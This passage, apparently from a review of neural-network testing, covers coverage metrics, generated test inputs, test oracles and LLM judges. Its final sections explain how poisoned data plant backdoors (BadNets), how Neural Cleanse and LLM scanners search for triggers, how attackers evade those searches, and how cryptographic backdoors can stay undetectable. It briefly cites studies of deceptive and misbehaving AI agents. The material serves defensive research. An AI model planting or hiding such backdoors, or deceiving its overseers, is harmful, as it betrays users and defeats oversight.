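These tests cover 19 of the 24 possible pairs of values, or 79 percent. The missing pairs include both pairs in which b and c differ. If b stood for a cancerous lesion and c for surgical ink on the skin, these tests could not distinguish a model that recognises cancer from one that recognises ink. The coverage record would show the gap even if nobody had suspected the ink, as long as someone had listed ink as a feature.

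Kuhn also reports a case with real images, detecting aircraft in satellite pictures. One set had 21,151 images of southern California and the other had 10,849 of northern California. A model trained on the southern set did worse on the northern set, but a model trained on the northern set did not do worse on the southern set. The researchers described each image by 12 features with three bins each. About 12 percent of the pairs of bins in the northern set were missing from the southern set, while only 2 percent of those in the southern set were missing from the northern set. Missing combinations may therefore explain the drop, though one comparison cannot establish this.

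Covering every pair gives testing a clear stopping point, but serious errors can remain. Suppose a failure occurs only when four coordinates each fall in one particular bin, which is true of one in every 10,000 combinations. A set of 100 tests has about a 1 percent chance of including that combination. Errors can also be smaller than a bin. If the range from 0 to 1 is divided into ten bins, a single test in the bin from 0.4 to 0.5 has about a one-in-five chance of hitting the spike between 0.44 and 0.46, but the bin counts as covered either way. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) similarly concludes that testing based on the distribution of the data can find more meaningful faults but gives no deterministic guarantee.

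### Generating common and rare images

Dola's doctoral thesis, *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* (2023), combines these ideas in two methods. Input distribution coverage measures an existing test set by filtering out invalid inputs, encoding the rest, and counting the combinations of bins they cover. CIT4DNN generates a test set that covers every combination by construction.

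CIT4DNN lists combinations of bins until every pair or triple has appeared. It then draws a point from each combination and decodes the point into an image. It runs two models on the image and, like DeepXplore, counts a disagreement as a fault.

The tester can also ask for rare images. Each coordinate follows a bell curve, so the distribution of a point's distance from the centre is known, and few points lie very close to the centre or very far from it. In an example with two coordinates, the ring between distances 2.898 and 3.255 contains 1 percent of random samples. If a point drawn from the chosen bins falls outside the ring, a solver moves it into the ring while keeping it in the same bins, for instance to (−0.2, 3), which is about 3.01 from the centre.

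This is much faster than sampling at random until rare points appear. In a band that holds about 0.01 percent of the distribution, CIT4DNN covered all feasible triples for handwritten digits with 16,100 tests in 74 seconds. Random sampling drew 1.5 billion points in an hour, but only 158,000 fell in the band, and they covered 88 percent of the triples. For common images, random sampling also covered every triple but needed between 3.3 and 7.2 times as many tests as CIT4DNN.

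Dola compared how often two models disagreed on common images, from the central 99 percent of the distribution, with how often they disagreed on images from the rare band. For the three classification tasks, the models' accuracy also limits how often they can disagree on held-out images. Two models can give different answers only if at least one is wrong, so the share of images on which they disagree cannot exceed the sum of their error rates.

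| Images | Highest possible on held-out data | Common generated images | Rare generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2.4% | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| Clothing | 14.2% | 24.4% | 27.0% |
| House numbers | 8.3% | 18.6% | 24.6% |
| Runway, heading angle | – | 12.9% | 17.0% |
| Road, steering angle | – | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Rare images revealed more disagreement per test in four of the five cases, but made no difference for steering. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) criticises CIT4DNN for targeting rare inputs rather than a model's weaknesses, since the two may not coincide.

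Even the common images caused far more disagreement than held-out images could. The generator may have found real weaknesses, since covering all combinations evenly gives more weight to unusual ones, but it may also have produced images with no clear right answer. Dola measured the realism of only the common images, by comparing them statistically with the test data and looking at samples. Nobody checked whether individual disagreements were real errors.

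### What people found when they checked the failures

For handwritten digits, Byun generated 1,000 images at random from a VAE that also took the intended digit as an input, then checked them by hand. He found that 977 were valid and that all but one of those had the right label. After he removed the invalid images and corrected the wrong label, four models classified between 99.8 and 100 percent of the remaining images correctly, compared with between 99.0 and 99.4 percent of the held-out images. Random sampling had therefore produced realistic tests, but they were worse at finding errors than the existing data.

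He then searched the latent space for points where a simple classifier was least certain of the digit, this time using a VAE that did not take the intended digit as an input. Of 1,000 images, 832 were valid, but only 327 of those had the right label. After he corrected the labels, the models' accuracy on the valid images was between 79.0 and 84.4 percent, so the search had found many real errors.

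Finding the genuine failures took a lot of work. Before any cleaning, one of the models appeared to fail on 651 of the 1,000 images. An inspector who checked all 651 would discard 512 as invalid or wrongly labelled and keep 139. A third method searched for uncertain points with the intended digit fixed in advance. It avoided most of the labelling errors but found almost no failures.

Byun suggests that the models were already so accurate on ordinary digits that they failed only near the boundaries between digits, where labels are least reliable. Other tasks might produce more unambiguous errors, but his VAEs were not good enough to test this. Their runway images, for example, lost details such as skid marks.

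Sampling a latent space also misses some errors that small pixel changes would reveal. *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (2022) explains that latent-space generators vary features of the image and filter out changes to individual pixels. To look for both kinds of error, a tester also has to search near each generated image.

### A generator can share the gaps in its data

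A VAE trained on the developer's data cannot be expected to produce what those data lack. Suppose that the data for the two-neuron network are spread evenly from 0 to 0.9, and a generator has a single latent coordinate z. A decoder that reproduces these data perfectly is

x = 0.9 × Φ(z)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If z is 0, x is 0.45. If z is 2, x is 0.88, and even at z = 4, which is extremely rare, x is only 0.89997. The tester can cover every bin of z and sample the rarest points without ever producing 0.95.

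A cruder decoder, x = 0.45 + 0.26z, matches only the average and spread of the data, but it happens to place about 4 percent of its samples above 0.9, where they would reveal the error. A validity filter trained on the same data might well discard those samples because they differ from that data. Improving the generator or tightening the filter can therefore make this error harder to find.

The objection is weaker for new combinations of familiar conditions. If the training images show snow by day and clear runways at dusk, a VAE with separate coordinates for snow and light could produce snow at dusk. This assumes that each factor carries over to many settings of the others, which Byun lists among the assumptions of the field. A particular VAE may not have learned separate coordinates, so a tester still has to inspect the decoded images. If no training image contains snow, there is no reason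 to expect the VAE to have a coordinate for it.

### Features and scenes that people define

Experts can extend testing beyond the available data by naming the conditions that matter. DeepHyperion takes features chosen by people, such as the brightness and slant of a digit, and builds a map with a cell for each combination of their values. It then alters inputs to fill as many cells as possible. The tester can see from an empty cell which combination is missing, without guessing what a latent coordinate represents.

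Dola found that on handwritten digits, CIT4DNN's common and rare images together filled more of this map in under three minutes than a later version of DeepHyperion did in an hour. So naming the features did not lead to more variety in that experiment. But the handwritten-digit dataset has few obvious gaps, so the comparison is weak evidence about conditions absent from the training data.

The house numbers from DeepJanus are better evidence on that question. DeepJanus works from curves rather than the colours and backgrounds in the collection, so its images were black and white. One automatic filter accepted none of the 100 images and the other accepted one, yet people judged 61 percent of the images on which they agreed to be valid. DeepJanus had therefore produced readable images well outside the data, nearly all of which an automatic filter would have rejected. But most of the images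 no longer showed a 5, so few were genuine failures. Riccio and Tonella left DeepJanus out of the part of the study on complex photographs because they found no suitable set of curves for them.

A simulator offers similar control over whole scenes. The tester sets the position of the aircraft, the height of the sun and the amount of rain, and the simulator draws what the camera would see. Because the scene's description includes the aircraft's position, moving the aircraft also updates the correct answer. Combinatorial testing works well here. Ten conditions with three settings each have 59,049 combinations but only 405 pairs of settings. Each scene covers 45 of those pairs, so covering them all takes at least nine scenes.

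Some failures develop over time, as when several gusts of wind push an aircraft off course. Adaptive stress testing, which researchers developed for aircraft collision avoidance, searches a simulator for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. If the disturbances d₁ to d_T are independent, it looks for a failing sequence that maximises

log p(d₁) + log p(d₂) + … + log p(d_T)

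For example, a failure might result from either one violent gust with a probability of 1 in 100,000 or two moderate gusts in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 100. The two moderate gusts together have a probability of 1 in 10,000, so the search ranks them higher. Engineers learn about the more likely danger first and can ignore extremely unlikely failures.

With a simulator, a developer can test x = 0.95, or snow at dusk, even if the training data contain neither. But the simulator can show snow, or a road where workers have removed a lane marking, only if a programmer included it. A failure in simulation is a good reason to investigate. As with other generated images, though, passed tests support a claim about real cameras only if the developer has shown that the model behaves similarly on simulated and real images.

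### Generators trained on wider data

A developer could use an image generator that has learned what snow looks like from someone else's photographs, instead of programming the snow. Many of the largest image generators are diffusion models. During training, an algorithm adds noise to images and a network learns to remove it. To produce a new image, the network starts with pure noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by a text prompt. A tester could list the pairs of conditions missing from the data and write a prompt for each, such as "a wet runway at dusk with snow on the grass".

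Tests of this approach have so far mostly pursued the first goal. For example, Mozumder and colleagues generated images from requirements with Flux, a close relative of diffusion models. Some of those images did not match their descriptions, and a mismatch would be harder to notice for a combination that nobody had seen before.

A more serious obstacle to the second goal is that the generator may need fine-tuning on the developer's own images, as Flux did. Fine-tuning teaches the generator where the camera sits and which side of the road cars use, but it may also make its scenes more like those the developer already had. To show that wider data fill the gap, an experiment would have to withhold a condition from both the model's training data and the fine-tuning data, generate images of it, and compare the model's failures on them with its failures on real photographs. In the runway network's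 case, the researchers could withhold every afternoon image, generate afternoon scenes, and check whether the network fails on them as it did in real afternoon light.

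## Judging an output when no requirement gives the answer

Suppose a generator produces a scene of a wet runway at dusk, and the network estimates that the aircraft is two metres left of the centre line. The tester still needs a way to decide whether that estimate is right, which is called a test oracle. In a requirements-based test, the requirement gives the expected output. A test for unintended behaviour deliberately uses inputs for which no requirement gives one, so the tester has nothing to compare the network's output with.

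Software engineers call this the oracle problem, and *Simulation-Driven Automated End-to-End Test and Oracle Inference* (2023) credits Weyuker with the first full description in 1982. Zhang and colleagues quote a remark by Davis and Weyuker that nobody would need to write programs with this problem if the correct answer were known. In conventional programs, a crash sometimes reveals a fault. In the experiments in *Neural-Based Test Oracle Generation* (2023), unexpected exceptions alone revealed more than half of the bugs. But a neural network returns a number for almost any input, so a tester needs some other sign that the number is wrong.

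### A slower program that has the answers

If a network replaces a working system, a tester can give both the same input and compare their answers. The ACAS Xu networks, for example, replace a table of collision-avoidance advice. Nobody has to label inputs by hand, so the tester can use many of them. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, had 384,221 inputs with known answers for just one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks.

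A table lists answers only for particular distances, angles and speeds. If one entry advises a left turn and the next a right turn, somebody has to decide what to advise halfway between them. Comparing outputs with the table also misses every error in the table itself. *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) points out that trusted references give precise verdicts but many projects have none. For example, no program, however slow, reads every camera image correctly.

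A developer who retrains a model could use the old version as the reference. Comparing the two shows what changed, but it cannot reveal a fault the old version already had. The tester of the altitude alert made the same mistake by entering silence as the expected result for status code 77.

### Models that developers built separately

In differential testing, which DeepXplore uses, the tester gives the same input to several systems that should meet the same specification. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) calls these systems pseudo-oracles, because a disagreement suggests that at least one of them is wrong.

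The method misses an error when the models give the same wrong answer. Suppose two models each err on 2 percent of inputs and give the same wrong answer on 1 percent. Out of 10,000 inputs, each model gets 200 wrong. The models agree on 100 of those, so the tester notices nothing. Disagreement exposes the other 100, half of each model's errors. If the errors were independent, both models would be wrong on only 4 in 10,000 inputs (0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004). Disagreement would then expose at least 98 percent of each model's errors.

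D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers from different random seeds, but the classifiers' errors were far from independent. Each network got about 24.1 percent of the photographs wrong, and two networks disagreed on an average of 16 percent. If only one network was wrong in each disagreement, comparing two networks exposed errors on 8 percent of photographs for each network and missed errors on 16.1 percent. If both were wrong in every disagreement, it exposed errors on 16 percent and missed errors on 8.1 percent. The comparison therefore missed about one third to two thirds of each network's errors. Models with different designs and separately collected data might share fewer errors, but they cost more to build.

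Differential testing is good at finding behaviour that training left to chance, but poor at finding behaviour that every model learns from the same data. Two copies of the two-neuron network that start training from different weights would disagree at x = 1, and the tester would see the problem. But if the output should level off at 0.9 and both developers penalise large weights, both copies return about 1, and comparing them doesn't reveal the error. Similarly, two skin-cancer classifiers trained on photographs with surgical ink would probably both rely on the ink.

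### Relations between outputs

A tester who doesn't know the right answer for an image may still know how the answer should change when the image does. If an aircraft is two metres left of the centre line, it must be two metres right of it in a mirror image. Such a rule is called a metamorphic relation. The tester mirrors any image, runs the network on both versions and reports a failure unless the two answers are equal in size and opposite in direction. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, stresses that this is economical because a relation defined once can be applied to millions of generated inputs.

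Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran the largest trial on language models so far, reported in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. They collected 191 relations from 44 papers, implemented 36 of them, and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes 2. Many relations require the answer to stay the same after a change that shouldn't affect it. In one test, GPT-4 answered that one statement neither followed from nor contradicted another, but after a paraphrase it answered that the statement did follow. At least one of those answers must be wrong, so the tester can detect an error without knowing the correct answer.

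On average, 18 percent of the tests failed. The researchers checked 937 failures by hand, and only about 60 percent were real. Some false failures occurred because a paraphrase had changed the meaning, and others because two acceptable answers differed in wording. A program decided whether two answers were similar enough, so, as Terragni notes, its similarity score became part of the oracle. Tests with human labels found more faults overall, but the relations caught 11 percent of the failures that those tests missed.

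A model can satisfy a relation and still be wrong. A runway network that always returns zero passes every mirror test. The skin-cancer classifier would pass a test that rotates the photograph, because the ink rotates with it. A test that erases the ink and requires the same answer would expose the error, but only someone who already suspected the ink would write it.

### Patterns of neuron activity

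Gopinath and colleagues looked inside the network for a substitute for the expected output. Their method runs the network on many inputs and records which neurons in a layer are active and whether the output has a desired property. It then learns a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the neurons, that predicts the property. Each path through the tree that leads only to outputs with the property becomes a candidate rule.

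In their small example, the first layer has two neurons, a = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and b = max(0, x₁ + x₂), and the desired property is that the network chooses class 1:

| x₁, x₂ | a | b | Class 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, −1 | active | inactive | yes |
| 1, −1 | active | inactive | yes |
| 1, 0 | active | active | yes |
| 4, 3 | active | active | no |
| 0, 1 | inactive | active | no |

The pattern "a active, b inactive" always occurs with class 1, so the algorithm makes it a rule. In this example, one can prove that the rule holds for every input. The pattern with both neurons active occurs with both classes, so the algorithm discards it. A tester can then treat a new input as suspect if it fits no rule for good outputs.

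On the ACAS Xu network, the method produced 25 patterns. One pattern for the advice "clear of conflict" covered 109,417 of the inputs, and the researchers proved a refined version of it within five minutes. They also found that, at one distance and pair of angles, neither aircraft's speed affects the advice. Domain experts confirmed that this finding was new and valid.

The rules depend on having errors to learn from. Every output of the two-neuron network is right on the developer's data, so a decision tree would have nothing to separate and would accept any input. Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, ran into this problem when they applied the method, in a tool called Prophecy, to a classifier of small colour photographs. The classifier made few errors on its training data, and Prophecy caught few errors on new images until the researchers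 balanced the right and wrong examples. They also ran SelfChecker, which raises an alarm if the values in most of the layers it examines resemble those of a different class:

| Check | Wrong answers caught | Right answers flagged | Alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker | 64% | 3% | 84% |
| Prophecy | 5% | 2% | 33% |
| Prophecy, balanced data | 74% | 18% | 51% |

Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) call such rules "likely specifications" in *Prophecy*. They tried them on CLIP, a much larger model that matches images to captions. They had 97 pictures of cars and trucks that CLIP got wrong. On images not used for learning, their rule for errors was right 36 percent of the time and caught 8 percent of the errors.

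### People and language models as judges

If no program can supply the answer, people can label the generated inputs. At ten seconds each, 10,000 images take one person about 28 hours. A person can read a digit, but can't tell from a photograph whether an aircraft is 1.8 or 2.3 metres from the centre line. People also disagree with each other. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators checked whether language model responses broke particular rules, and pairs of annotators gave the same verdict on 80 of 90 items. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.76.

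A language model is much faster. In the same study, the model judge agreed with people 86.7 percent of the time (a kappa of 0.71), almost as often as people agreed with each other. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports similar kappa values of 0.72 and 0.82 for two sets of 25 cases about the safety of AI agents.

Overall agreement can hide errors that mostly go one way. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests language models on human rights, the judges Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable responses. Fanar missed about 14 violations for every false alarm with one prompt, about 20 with another, and about 5 when the prompt included examples. ChatGPT made more false alarms than misses. Agreement also depends on the type of check. For *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), three annotators labelled 200 cases of coding agents at work. Model judges agreed well with them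 on narrow checks, such as whether an agent had exhausted its resources, but struggled to follow a long log and decide whether the agent had obeyed its instructions.

Measuring a judge's errors also requires test items with reliable answers. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) asked judges to choose between a true and a false answer. One judge chose correctly on 96 percent of English items but only 64 percent of Turkish ones, because a length limit meant for the judges' one-letter replies had cut many of the false Turkish answers to a few words. With a longer limit, the gap disappeared. No statistical check had revealed the fault. The gap had persisted when the sample grew from 50 to 500, and a controlled experiment had seemed to explain it another way. Ballı found the fault only by reading the items, and recommends reading 15 to 20 from each condition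 before calculating anything.

### About 100 false alarms for each fault

Suppose one in 10,000 generated inputs reveals a real fault, and the oracle wrongly flags 1 percent of correct outputs. An inspector would then have to check about 100 false alarms for each real fault, even if the oracle caught every fault. Reducing this to one false alarm per fault would require an oracle that wrongly flags only one correct output in 10,000.

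Published results look better than this partly because faults are common in the test sets. About a fifth of the answers that SelfChecker examined were wrong, so most of its alarms were real. If one answer in 10,000 were wrong and SelfChecker's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, it would raise about 460 false alarms for each error it caught.

Language models used as judges have the same problem. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to judge whether AI agents had lied. GPT-5.1 agreed with the human consensus on 92.8 percent of verdicts, and people rejected 9.3 percent of its "lie" labels. The check covered 60 selected items, and people would reject a much larger share of those labels if lies were rare. By the formula for runs of passed tests, showing that a judge flags fewer than one sound output in 10,000 would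 take about 30,000 sound outputs without a false alarm, and someone would first have to establish that those outputs were sound.

Testers can increase the share of apparent failures that are genuine by searching for errors instead of sampling at random. When Byun did this with handwritten digits, 139 of 651 apparent failures were genuine. Testers can also require two oracles to agree before flagging an output. If each oracle wrongly flags 1 percent of sound outputs and their mistakes are independent, the pair raises about one false alarm for every 100 that a single oracle would raise. But a blurred image might cause both to err, and the pair misses any fault that either oracle misses.

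### Does detection amount to finding missing requirements?

Every oracle relies on its designer's expectation of the output. Under one of Cho and colleagues' most effective relations, writing a text's nouns and adjectives in capitals should make its sentiment stronger. That is reasonable, but a developer might want a model that ignores capitals. An alarm shows only that the output differs from what the designer expected. The behaviour becomes a fault when someone decides that it is unwanted. Zhang and colleagues likewise define a machine-learning bug as an imperfection that makes existing conditions differ from required ones, so a bug presupposes a requirement.

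The second goal of verification can be seen as a search for missing requirements. The skin-cancer classifier fits this view well. Once a doctor decides that ink must not affect the diagnosis, a tester can write an ordinary requirements-based test for it. Conventional practice has the same step, since incomplete requirements are one recognised explanation for unexecuted code.

The conclusion goes too far for systems whose requirements already cover every input. The two-neuron network's output of 3.45 at x = 0.95 breaks the requirement y = x, and only a test was missing. A runway network may have a requirement that limits its error on every image in the operational design domain. That requirement still applies to a generated image, but the tester lacks the true distance needed to check it. The conclusion fits best where the requirements cover only part of what a system does. For example, a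 driving model may be required not to accelerate towards a nearby car but have no requirement for a road whose markings workers have removed.

Even there, the two goals require different work. A developer who only wants to meet requirements can stop when every listed requirement has passed, but one who also wants to detect unintended functionality must keep looking for behaviour that somebody should assess. In a conventional program, structural coverage helps with this search even when nobody has an expectation about the output. For example, it made the branch for status code 77 stand out before anyone knew that the branch was dangerous. The oracles for a trained model work only if someone already has an expectation, so they are least useful for errors that nobody would think to question.

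The decision also has to come from people who know what the system is for. If a developer discovers a behaviour and writes a requirement allowing it merely because the model already does it, the record will look complete but any danger will remain. Under Holloway's scheme, the developer would instead have to show that the behaviour has no unacceptable effect on safety.

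## Hidden functions in models

A model can pass all its requirements-based tests and still have a function nobody asked for. The clearest examples are backdoors, which act only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The altitude alert in effect had one, with status code 77 as its trigger. Researchers who plant a backdoor know what it does, so they can check whether a detection method finds it. This makes backdoors useful for testing such methods, even for developers who have no reason to fear sabotage.

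### How poisoned data plant a backdoor

An attacker can plant a hidden function in a network without changing its code or design. The attacker copies some of the training images, adds the trigger to each copy, gives the copies the label they want, and puts them in the training set. Training reduces the error on these copies as well as on the ordinary images, so the network learns to assign that label to images containing the trigger, regardless of what else they show.

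Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (*BadNets*, 2017) first tried planting a hidden function in a network that reads handwritten digits. They brightened pixels in a corner that is always dark in the original images and labelled each altered training image as the next digit up, so a 3 became a 4. The resulting network misread 0.48 percent of ordinary test digits, slightly fewer than the 0.50 percent for a network trained on clean data. When the bright pixels were present, it answered with the next digit up 99.4 percent of the time.

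They then trained networks to read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it carried a sticker about the size of a Post-it note:

| Sticker | Average accuracy on ordinary signs | Stop signs with the sticker read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean network) | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

A buyer who tested the "flower" network on ordinary photographs would have preferred it to the clean one. The "bomb" network's accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 to 76.3 percent, which might have raised suspicion but would not have led anyone to look for a sticker.

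Gu and colleagues found that a backdoor can survive retraining. They retrained the last layers of a backdoored network on clean images of Swedish traffic signs. The resulting network classified 74.9 percent of ordinary Swedish signs correctly, but 61.6 percent when the trigger was present. When they retrained a clean network the same way, the trigger changed accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points.

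The researchers also found three groups of neurons in the traffic-sign network that were active only when the trigger was in the image. A coverage record from ordinary images should show such neurons as inactive. Other backdoors affect neuron coverage less. In Usman and colleagues' experiment, the one with the white square barely changed it.

### Searching for the trigger

In 2019, Wang and colleagues introduced Neural Cleanse, a method that detects backdoors by generating tests. If a network has a backdoor, one small change should be enough to make it classify every image as the attacker's class. The tester can therefore search for such a change without knowing what the trigger looks like.

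For each class t, an algorithm looks for a pattern and a mask. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which determines how far the pattern replaces the original:

altered image = (1 − mask) × image + mask × pattern

The algorithm adjusts both to minimise

error in assigning the altered images to class t + λ × sum of the mask values

The first term is small when the network puts every altered image in class t. The second penalises large changes, and λ sets their relative weight. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes an implementation that also penalises ragged masks and takes up to 300 steps for each class.

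Some change will usually work for any class, so the tester compares the sizes. Suppose the smallest masks for the ten digits are 62, 65, 68, 70, 71, 73, 75, 9, 78 and 80. The median is 70.5, and the median distance from it is 5. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) explains how to turn these figures into an anomaly index:

index = distance from the median / (1.4826 × median distance)

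The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations. For the mask of size 9, the index is 61.5 / 7.4, or 8.3. No other mask scores above 1.3. The usual threshold is 2, so the tester concludes that the eighth class, the digit 7, is the target of a backdoor. The search also gives an approximate copy of the trigger, which the developer can use to retrain the network.

In the original experiments, which included digits, traffic signs and faces, every backdoored network had an index above 3 and every clean one had an index below 2. The method also avoids much of the oracle problem. The altered images need no labels, because no small patch should make a network classify every image the same way.

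### Backdoors that escape the search

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that Neural Cleanse assumes the trigger works on images from every class. The BadNets digit attack breaks this assumption. It turns each digit into a different one, so no single class stands out. The amount of computation also grows with the number of classes. At 300 steps per class, a network with 1,000 classes would take 300,000 steps.

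A larger trigger is harder to find, according to the review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020). This makes sense because a trigger that covers much of the image needs a large mask, which is not an outlier.

Later attackers designed backdoors with Neural Cleanse in mind. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) hides triggers in up to three channels of an image. Neural Cleanse missed these backdoors in networks trained on one dataset of small photographs. On another dataset, it flagged a network as backdoored but did not recover the true triggers. For the attack in *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024), no class had an index above 2. The attackers ran these tests themselves, so the results show that an attacker can defeat the search, but not how often it would fail against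 attackers who don't know about it.

Reconstructing triggers can also produce false alarms. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports patches that worked almost perfectly for classes that nobody had poisoned. One reconstructed trigger for the class "airplane" looked like an actual airplane. A network that answers "airplane" when an airplane is pasted into the picture is arguably right, so a small mask may show only that the class is easy to depict in a small area. The paper also reports that the search can settle on a poor solution and miss even the simple patches it was meant to find.

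### Triggers made of words

Hidden triggers are harder to search for in language models than in image classifiers. A tester can search for an image trigger by changing each pixel slightly and keeping the changes that help, but words can't be changed in such small steps. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are 10¹⁵ possible triggers of three pieces each. The tester also has no list of classes to work through, because the hidden response could be any text.

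Planting a trigger may be fairly easy. In October 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggesting that poisoning attacks are easier than researchers had believed.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a practical scanner for backdoors in models whose weights are public. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner tries to make the model repeat poisoned examples that it memorised in training. It then looks for strings that recur in these examples and ranks them by their effect on the model's outputs and on its attention, the mechanism that relates each word to the others. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It works best on fixed triggers, may miss those that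 depend on context, and has no formal guarantee.

However, a model may not have memorised its poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) backdoored a model and found only weak evidence that it had memorised the poisoned examples.

Their own method needs no memorised examples. They take a second model, assumed to be clean, and fine-tune it until its internal values match those of the suspect model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger, so the second model learns the ordinary behaviour but not the hidden behaviour. They then run both models on new prompts and examine those on which the internal values differ most. This resembles differential testing, except that the researchers train the second model to agree with the first. Training a copy to match the two-neuron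 network from x = 0 to 0.9 would not require the copy to learn the weight of 50, so the two would probably differ at x = 0.95.

Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of ten prompts for each suspect model. The score below is 1 if the groups most closely related to the hidden behaviour come first:

| What triggers the hidden behaviour | Random order | Ranking by difference |
|---|---|---|
| Obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter | 0.18 | 0.78 |
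| A fixed suffix that unlocks harmful answers | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| A fixed marker that signals deployment | 0.17 | 0.40 |

The method usually leads a tester close to a trigger, but not to the exact trigger. In the Harry Potter model, prompts with the exact trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, while near misses scored less than 4 above. The tester therefore needs a pool that already includes prompts close to the trigger. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the pool without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers also specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers because they expected any large collection to contain them. That is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for an arbitrary string of characters.

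Some evidence suggests that testers can expose a hidden function without finding its exact trigger. In experiments reported in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words other than the planted ones also set off the harmful responses. But finding where a model recognises a trigger does not necessarily make it possible to turn the behaviour off. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a known trigger, and found internal features that detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not always control the language switch.

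### Backdoors that no efficient tester can find

Better algorithms and faster computers might improve all of these methods, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no such improvement will be enough to detect some backdoors. Their results apply to efficient testers, meaning those whose running time does not grow explosively with the size of the problem.

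The first result is that, if secure digital signatures exist, an attacker can hide a function from testers who can only give the model inputs and look at its answers. A signature scheme has a secret key, which its owner uses to sign messages, and a public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. The attacker can make any model check whether the faintest details of an input form a valid signature on the rest of it. If they do, the model returns the attacker's answer, and otherwise it behaves normally. The attacker can turn any image into a trigger by altering those details. To trigger the hidden function, a tester without the secret key would have to forge a signature. If a random guess succeeds once in 2¹²⁸ attempts, guessing a billion times a second would take about 10²² years on average.

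Someone who could read this model's internals might notice the added check, much as a reviewer could notice the branch for status code 77. The second result rules out such detection for certain training methods based on "random features". In these methods, the first layer's weights are random and fixed, and training sets only the later weights. The attacker uses the prescribed data and training program but draws the random weights in a secret pattern. The proof assumes that no efficient program can distinguish these weights from ordinary random ones, based on problems cryptographers widely believe to be hard. If that assumption holds, no efficient tester can find the backdoor, even with all the weights and training data.

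So a buyer who lets an untrusted company train a model cannot rely on any general, efficient test to show that the model has no backdoor. The theorem does not imply that most backdoors are this hard to detect, and those in BadNets were not. The second result covers only particular training methods. It also requires the attacker to control the random numbers used in training, so a developer can prevent this attack by generating them independently and repeating the training. Neither result shows how often unintended functions arise by accident.

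Backdoors are harder to hide when the attacker can only poison the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors planted only through the labels of training examples. If 5,000 labelled examples were enough to teach the model which inputs are triggers, a defender with 5,000 examples of the same kind can run the same training and learn the rule too. The attacker cannot prevent this by choosing a rule that is too hard to learn, because the model would also fail to learn it.

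Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attacker and the defender both succeeded more often as they used more examples. When the secret made the rule cryptographically hard to learn, neither did better than chance.

The defender in this argument already has examples of inputs that set off the backdoor. Kaneko says these examples might come from deliberate attacks on the model or from analysing an incident, and that reconstructing a trigger rule is a different task from noticing a backdoor. The result is therefore more helpful after the first failure than before it.

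### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A developer may not need to detect a backdoor in order to disable it. Goldwasser and other colleagues made this reply to the theorem in 2025, and the two-neuron network can illustrate one form of it. Take a version that is right everywhere except for the spike between 0.44 and 0.46. For x = 0.45, it returns 1.45. Instead of accepting that answer, the user can draw a random number r between 0 and 0.5 and calculate

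y(x + r) − y(r)

With r = 0.2, this is 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45, the right answer. Only about 6 percent of the possible values of r would put either input inside the spike. A user who repeats the calculation several times and takes the median will almost always get the right answer without learning that the spike exists.

This works because the intended function is a straight line, so the answers at two other inputs determine the answer at 0.45. Goldwasser and colleagues proved similar results for other functions with a simple mathematical form. But nobody knows such a form for recognising a stop sign, and adding two photographs together does not give a meaningful photograph.

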